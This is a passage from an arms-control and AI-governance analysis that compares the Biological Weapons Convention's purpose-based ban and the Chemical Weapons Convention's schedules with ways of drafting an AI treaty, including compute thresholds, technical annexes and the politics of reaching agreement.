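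The dispute then moved to the Ninth Review Conference, which opened a few weeks later. Sundelson and colleagues listened to the recordings and found that delegates spent more than three hours on the allegations and related matters. Russia proposed detailed procedures for Article VI and a form on which states would disclose biological work outside their own territory. Another government might have won support for either idea, but members who accepted them from Russia risked lending credibility to its claims.

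### The working group and the 2027 conference

The same conference set up the working group that has met since 2023. The conference's president, Leonardo Bencini, said no issue would be "off the table" for the group, including verification and legally binding measures. The United States had also softened its position, and its delegation called for members to explore "possible verification measures". Dando and Whitby regard this as the end of a two-decade stalemate.

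By August 2026, delegates had provisionally agreed on about nine-tenths of the group's draft report. That share probably overstates their progress, because negotiators tend to leave the hardest passages until last.

The proposed body of scientific advisers could explain what a discovery means for Article I and suggest better methods of detection. *UNIDIR advances dialogue on science and technology for the Biological Weapons Convention* (Lopez Conte, 2026) describes discussions on both scientific advice and practical tools. But advisers who review published research would not find a secret laboratory unless members also gave someone the right to look for one.

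UN Secretary-General António Guterres told delegates in a video message at the opening of the group's December 2026 session that the treaty had no permanent body to assess science, no dedicated mechanism for international cooperation and no way to verify compliance (The Brussels Times, *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons*, 2026). The 2027 review conference can take up whatever the group agrees. A science body looks easier to agree on than verification, because governments give up less by listening to advisers than by admitting inspectors.

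### What lists and inspectors add

The Chemical Weapons Convention has both a general purpose criterion, which determines what is banned, and three lists of chemicals, called schedules. The schedules mainly determine which chemicals states must declare and which facilities inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) routinely visit. A member state can also ask the OPCW to inspect a site that handles no listed chemical.

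Soviet chemists developed the Novichok nerve agents during the Cold War. The agents were not on the schedules in March 2018, when attackers used one in Salisbury, England, against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer. The agent was still banned, because nobody had a permitted purpose for using it. OPCW experts confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility.

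In November 2019 CWC members agreed to add several Novichok agents to the strictest schedule, and the change took effect in June 2020. From then on, states had to declare any facility that made those agents, accept inspections of it and keep quantities within tight limits. The Salisbury attack was already unlawful before the agents were listed.

Two months later someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a nerve agent. OPCW laboratories found that it resembled the newly listed chemicals but was not itself on the schedules. The general criterion still covered the agent, but a treaty that relied only on its list would not have.

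Inspectors have not prevented every violation. Syria joined the CWC in 2013 and handed over a declared stockpile for destruction. In 2017, investigators from the UN and the OPCW concluded that the Syrian government had used sarin, a nerve agent, in an attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun that April. Investigators also found that it had used chlorine, a common industrial chemical not listed in the CWC's schedules. Syria denied the charges, and Russia vetoed an extension of the joint investigation. Still, the investigators had reached a finding, while the BWC's procedures produced none over Ukraine.

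The CWC's inspectors have also overseen the destruction of states' declared stockpiles, which Dando and Whitby report is now complete. The BWC could not simply copy this system. A chemical inspector can compare the tonnes a factory bought with the tonnes it used or sold. A biological inspector would learn much less from such accounting, because a laboratory can destroy a culture and later grow a new one from a tiny sample.

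### What the wording changed

Soviet and Russian officials have defended the old programme by denying that it existed or by describing it as defensive. According to Zilinskas, Russia's position since Putin took office has been that the Soviet Union did only the defensive research that the BWC permits, which is a claim about the research's purpose. If Article I had banned a list of microbes, Soviet lawyers could have argued that an engineered strain was not on the list. Its actual wording ruled out that excuse, but falsely claiming that the research was defensive served the Soviet Union almost as well, because no inspector could test the claim.

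The ban did put the Soviet Union at one disadvantage. Soviet officials classified the biological programme more highly than the nuclear one because it was about to become illegal. A state cannot openly threaten an enemy with weapons it is hiding, so the Soviet Union gave up whatever deterrent value its biological weapons had. But secrecy also had advantages, because the weapons would have come as a surprise in a war and other governments had more difficulty proving that the programme existed.

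The treaty's influence is easiest to trace in the national laws that members passed to meet their duty under Article IV. Many members were slow to act. Peace Magazine's *How to Prevent a Biological Arms Race* named only seven countries that had written the ban into their own law, and the United States was not one of them. An American bill had a House subcommittee hearing in May 1990 and became law that month, 15 years after the treaty took effect. The law made it a crime to develop or possess a biological agent for use as a weapon. A purpose test suits a criminal court better than an international inspector, because prosecutors often have to prove intent and can use search warrants and sworn testimony to do it. Fear of terrorism also helped produce such laws.

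The broadest claim for the BWC is that it supported a norm, a shared belief that no decent state has these weapons. Pearson, in *The Fourth BWC Review Conference* (1997), credited it with establishing "a strong legal norm" against developing, holding or using them. Governments' behaviour fits this claim. Governments with secret programmes have denied having them, and Russia used its accusation against the United States to embarrass it.

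But the stigma is older than the BWC. In 1938 the Soviet defence commissar, Kliment Voroshilov, said publicly that his country was "fully prepared" to answer a gas or germ attack in kind. Soviet leaders considered this a serious indiscretion, because they wanted the world to believe that only capitalist states had such weapons. He said this 34 years before the BWC opened for signature, though 13 years after the Geneva Protocol.

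The clearest case of a major power giving up biological weapons also came before the treaty, so the treaty did not cause it. Nixon renounced the weapons in 1969 after a review in which advisers judged them unreliable and worried that American research would show poorer countries how to build a cheap weapon of mass destruction. The treaty may have helped later governments keep to that decision.

Many members never had a programme, but it is hard to tell whether the ban restrained them or whether they lacked interest, found a reliable weapon too difficult to make or feared retaliation. A count of known violators is also a poor guide, because it would omit any programme that stayed secret. Government records would be better evidence if they showed that officials wanted biological weapons but dropped the idea because Article I forbade them. Available accounts of the Soviet programme suggest that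 officials treated the ban mainly as a reason for secrecy.

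## Can an AI treaty be drafted the same way?

Few writers on AI agreements have drawn on the statements BWC members have made about new science. Those who mention the treaty mostly use it as a warning about verification. In *Governing dual-use technologies*, Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) studied five security arrangements and concluded that a lack of verification had undermined the BWC. They also count the BWC among the agreements that have had to adapt to new technology, but the lesson they draw is that governing bodies need technical experts.

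*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites the BWC for its regular review conferences and the voluntary confidence-building measures that came out of them. The paper's draft treaty would stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) draws instead on nuclear treaties, where states have more than 50 years' experience of checking one another's compliance.

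### The case for copying Article I

The case for modelling an AI treaty on Article I depends on three claims. The first is that a ban on a purpose does not go out of date the way a list of technologies does. The second is that members can keep a shared reading of the ban by restating it at regular meetings. The third is that people can recognise harmful AI by its purpose, as they can a biological weapon.

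BWC members abandoned their list of scientific fields in 2006, which supports the claim about naming technologies. AI would probably outgrow such a list faster. Scher and colleagues warn that a ban on machine learning alone might encourage researchers to develop methods outside the definition.

The evidence on regular restatement is mixed. The BWC's understandings survived two review conferences that produced no declaration, so an AI treaty could probably survive some failed meetings too, if its members only had to interpret its wording. If they also had to update a number, each failed meeting would leave the treaty a little more out of date.

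The claim about recognising harmful AI by its purpose is the weakest part of the argument.

### Where a purpose test breaks down

The general purpose criterion works for toxins partly because peaceful needs, such as doctors' need for botulinum toxin, have limits. Peaceful needs for AI have no similar limit, so a company that trains a bigger model can usually say truthfully that it wants a better medical assistant or programming tool. Under a rule that copied Article I, almost any type and size of model would have a peaceful justification.

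A purpose test would still cover AI that a state builds for a hostile end. A government that trained a model to disable another country's hospitals would have no peaceful justification for it, however the model was designed. But many people who want an AI treaty worry about accidents and loss of control, which can happen without a hostile purpose. Scher and colleagues fear that an artificial superintelligence could cause human extinction as a side effect of pursuing some other goal, even if its developers had only wanted to cure diseases.

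Scher and colleagues discuss this drafting problem using the example of the protocol on blinding lasers, which bans lasers "specifically designed" to blind people permanently. They point out that such wording is not meant to prevent people from making a dangerous system by accident, and say that an ASI treaty must be.

Drafters could instead define the banned AI by its effect (what it does or could do) or by its function (the job it performs). The European Union's AI Act of 2024 already has such a rule, which bans AI systems that use manipulative techniques "with the objective, or the effect of" seriously distorting people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. A company can therefore break this rule without intending to distort anyone's behaviour.

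Regulators can judge manipulation after it has happened, but a treaty against catastrophe has to work beforehand. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit training according to what the finished system can do, but they chose a different measure because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. Testing a finished model is not straightforward either. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a report from the evaluation group METR, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

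Baker gives the example of a rule that would require developers to stop training a model if its ability to carry out cyberattacks reached a set level on an objective test. This rule is easier to apply than a general ban on dangerous effects, but it is not capability-neutral, because it depends on one named ability and a fixed level of performance. Under this rule, developers could keep training a model that was dangerous in some other way.

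### What current texts say

The Council of Europe's framework convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, defines an AI system very broadly, as a machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions or decisions. The definition doesn't specify a design, level of ability or amount of computation, so it is technology-neutral and capability-neutral.

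The drafters could use such a broad definition because the convention does not ban AI systems. A ban on everything that met the definition would include spam filters. The convention instead requires governments to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights and to consider whether some uses need a moratorium or ban, and it does not cover national defence. It also provides for the parties to meet and recommend how to interpret it, which closely parallels the BWC's additional understandings.

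Governments discussing autonomous weapons have chosen to define them by what they do. They meet under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. In September 2026 an expert group agreed by consensus that a lethal autonomous weapon system is a combination of weapons and technological components "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", with loss of life and without intervention by a human operator. The wording does not mention AI, so it would cover weapons that follow simple programmed rules as well as designs nobody has thought of yet.

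In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the lawyer Aurel Sari doubts that the governments agree on what their text means. Earlier drafts covered only components that were "functionally integrated" with a weapon. A weather station that sends data to a missile battery would not have counted, because the battery can fire without it. The final text requires only that components are "operating together". The group's chair said the meaning had not really changed. Sari thinks it may have, and that the word "capable" could bring in sensors and software because they might one day help to select a target. States might then have to review the legality of equipment that is not itself a weapon.

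The text has no binding force. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) judged it a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty, and Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) found wide support for using the group's work that way. Midway through the CCW's review conference in November, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, from the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument.

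But the conference works by consensus, and Russia rejected the word "negotiate". *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the majority gave way during the last night. A "protocol" became "an instrument", and a reference to "prohibitions and restrictions" disappeared. On 21 November governments agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without deciding whether it would be binding.

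The EU's AI Act uses a technical threshold for the most capable general-purpose models. It presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities" if training it took more than 10^25 operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros). The developer then has extra duties, such as testing the model and reducing serious risks, but may still sell it. These rules have applied since August 2025. A developer whose model crosses the threshold can argue that it is not that risky, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold on other grounds.

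Scher and colleagues' draft, published in November 2025, is much stricter, but no government has adopted it. Its first article forbids states to develop ASI "by any means", which serves the same purpose as the BWC's "whatever their origin or method of production". The draft defines ASI as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. That definition is technology-neutral, but it depends on an ability that nobody could safely test, so in practice the draft relies mostly on numerical limits on training. States would have to prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations, and developers would need approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. For AI that predates the treaty, the limit on further training would be 10^23 operations.

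Scher and colleagues cite two precedents for these limits: the 1974 treaty that capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons and the 1922 naval treaty that capped the size of warships. They argue that a numerical limit prevents disputes over "differing interpretations of qualitative language".

### One ban drafted three ways

As an illustration, suppose governments wanted to ban AI that could shut down a country's electricity supply. They might write the ban in any of these ways:

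- **List:** No state shall build or use the AI systems named in the annex.
- **Threshold:** No state shall train an AI model with more than 10^25 operations.
- **Purpose or effect:** No state shall build an AI system, whatever its design or method of training, if it intends the system to cause a prolonged national power failure or could foresee that the system might cause one by itself.

| Case | List | Threshold | Purpose or effect |
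|---|---|---|---|
| A stronger model trained with only 5 × 10^24 operations | Allowed until members add it | Allowed | Banned if the state could foresee the danger |
| A new design that links thousands of small models | Allowed until members add it | Allowed if each model counts separately | Banned if the state could foresee the danger |
| A system that a state says is for testing its own grid's defences | Banned if named | Banned only above the line | Allowed on purpose, but perhaps banned on effect |

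The purpose-or-effect draft covers the stronger model and the new design without amendment, but it handles the defensive claim less well. If the system could black out a country by itself, the effect part of the ban applies even to an honest government looking for weak points in its own grid. Drafters would probably add an exception for defensive work in a sealed test network. A dishonest government could then claim the exception, much as Soviet and Russian officials described their biological programme as defensive.

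Under the threshold draft, the government's motives would not matter, and inspectors could look for evidence in chips, electricity use and computer records. But the draft would ban a large model for forecasting the weather while allowing a smaller one that could attack the grid. The list of named systems would be simple to read but easy to evade, since a developer could retrain a system slightly and rename it.

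### How computation thresholds age

A limit on training computation weakens as developers learn to get the same ability from fewer operations. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation needed falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a little over four years from now, a model that takes 10^24 operations to train today would need about 10^22. Their draft would prohibit today's training run, but a developer would not have to report the later one if it stayed just under the reporting threshold. They therefore also want to restrict research into more efficient training.

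President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report to the US government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, a threshold no publicly known model had reached at the time. On 4 December 2026, the AI company Anthropic disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but if it were still in force, most of Anthropic's 2026 models would fall below its threshold despite being far more capable than any model that existed in 2023.

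The disclosure does not make every threshold obsolete. A model trained with slightly under 10^26 operations would still be well above the EU's threshold, and the ASI draft would ban it outright. Drafters can make a threshold last longer by setting it low, but a low threshold also restricts many models that are harmless today. Scher and colleagues estimated that 50 to 100 models were already above 10^24 operations in mid-2025.

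*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, called Anthropic's figures "really bad news" for agreements that rely on checking computation, because unmonitored groups of chips might soon be large enough to train dangerous models. Someone replied that Anthropic's statement covers most of the year's models, so the strongest may have used more computation.

Scher and colleagues' figures suggest that the worry is premature at 10^26 operations but reasonable at 10^25. They calculate that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would take about two years to perform 10^24 operations. At that rate, finishing in 100 days would take about 12,000 chips for 10^26 operations and about 1,200 for 10^25. Scher and colleagues think governments could find a site with 10,000 chips fairly easily, but they are unsure about one with 1,000. Kaplan's statement that many of the models used considerably less than 10^26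 is therefore important.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model can compress text after the first stage of its training. Loss reflects improvements in algorithms, which a count of operations does not. But Kaplan notes that it does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage used to teach models to write code and solve scientific problems. A developer could make a model much more capable at that stage without crossing a limit on loss.

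### A broad ban with a technical annex

Governments can check a numerical threshold more easily than they can agree on a model's purpose or likely effect, but a threshold becomes outdated as technology changes, unlike a ban based on purpose or effect. Drafters could use both, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does. The treaty's main text would ban AI systems by purpose or effect, and an annex would set the thresholds. A state whose work exceeded a threshold would have to declare it and admit inspectors. A dangerous system would still be banned even if it fell below the thresholds.

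The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues presumes that anyone who exceeds its training limits without permission is trying to create ASI. An inspector would then have to prove only that the training took place, which is far easier than proving what the developer wanted. The presumption also applies to people with harmless aims, so the draft lets officials authorise larger training runs for uses such as medicine and self-driving vehicles.

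An annex need not rely on computation alone. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents and how a company divides its computing power. These measures would remain relevant if training methods changed, but they depend on access to a company's internal records. Anthropic says it plans to give outside evaluators such access. A treaty would have to require the same of developers who would rather refuse, or its members would depend on self-reporting, as BWC members do.

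Somebody also has to keep the annex up to date. Baker writes that a computation threshold should change as algorithms improve, so that it still covers high-risk work. Review conferences every five years would be far too slow for this. If the computation needed for a given AI ability falls by a factor of three each year, it falls about 240-fold in five years. Even the CWC's procedure might be too slow. Its members took 27 months after the Salisbury attack to bring Novichok agents under the schedules, and in that time the computation needed would fall about twelvefold.

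The EU has a faster method. The European Commission can change the AI Act's threshold itself, and the change takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member governments object, normally within three months. This works because EU countries already share a legislature and courts. Rival powers would probably not give an international official so much authority.

Scher and colleagues propose a compromise in which the head of a technical body could change the thresholds immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless an executive council approved it. The council would begin with two members, the United States and China, each with a veto. If they disagreed, the old, looser threshold would return, although more efficient algorithms would have made it weaker in the meantime. Drafters could instead have the threshold fall automatically every year unless the council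 voted to stop it, so that a deadlock would make the rule stricter.

The draft also gives the United States and China a great deal of power over the other members. Those members could attend a review conference every three years and recommend amendments, but only the council could adopt them. An amendment to the BWC applies only to the members that accept it. Smaller states might refuse to join a treaty that the two governments could rewrite without them. The treaty could instead let the council change only the numbers in the annex and require wider consent for changes to the ban itself.

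### Would states agree at all?

In *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, Lewis (2026) argues that governments have little interest in formal agreements on AI. Lewis thinks the major powers would first have to share a sense of the danger and of the need to act, as American and Soviet leaders did after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and sees little sign of this in China or Russia. Lewis treats the BWC as an existing agreement that governments might supplement.

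Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their treaty does not exist. They propose starting with smaller steps, such as sharing information and giving notice of large training runs. Baker's history of nuclear arms control gives this approach some support, since the strongest inspection systems all grew out of weaker ones.

Lewis also warns that states propose limits that suit themselves. In past talks on conventional arms, China suggested thresholds that covered American weapons but not its own. States could use the same tactic with computation thresholds, because a country with few advanced chips but efficient algorithms would gain from a strict limit on computation. A test of purpose or effect is harder to design in one's own favor, since it does not depend on which resources a country has.

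Broad wording can also make it easier for governments to agree, because each can accept the text under its own interpretation. This was enough to produce a shared definition in the talks on autonomous weapons, but Sari expects the unresolved questions to return in any future negotiation. Russia's objections in November were more basic, since it would not accept any commitment to negotiate. Løvold concludes that governments that want binding rules will now have to pursue them outside the CCW. Russia and the United States could not veto a treaty there, but it would not bind them unless they joined.
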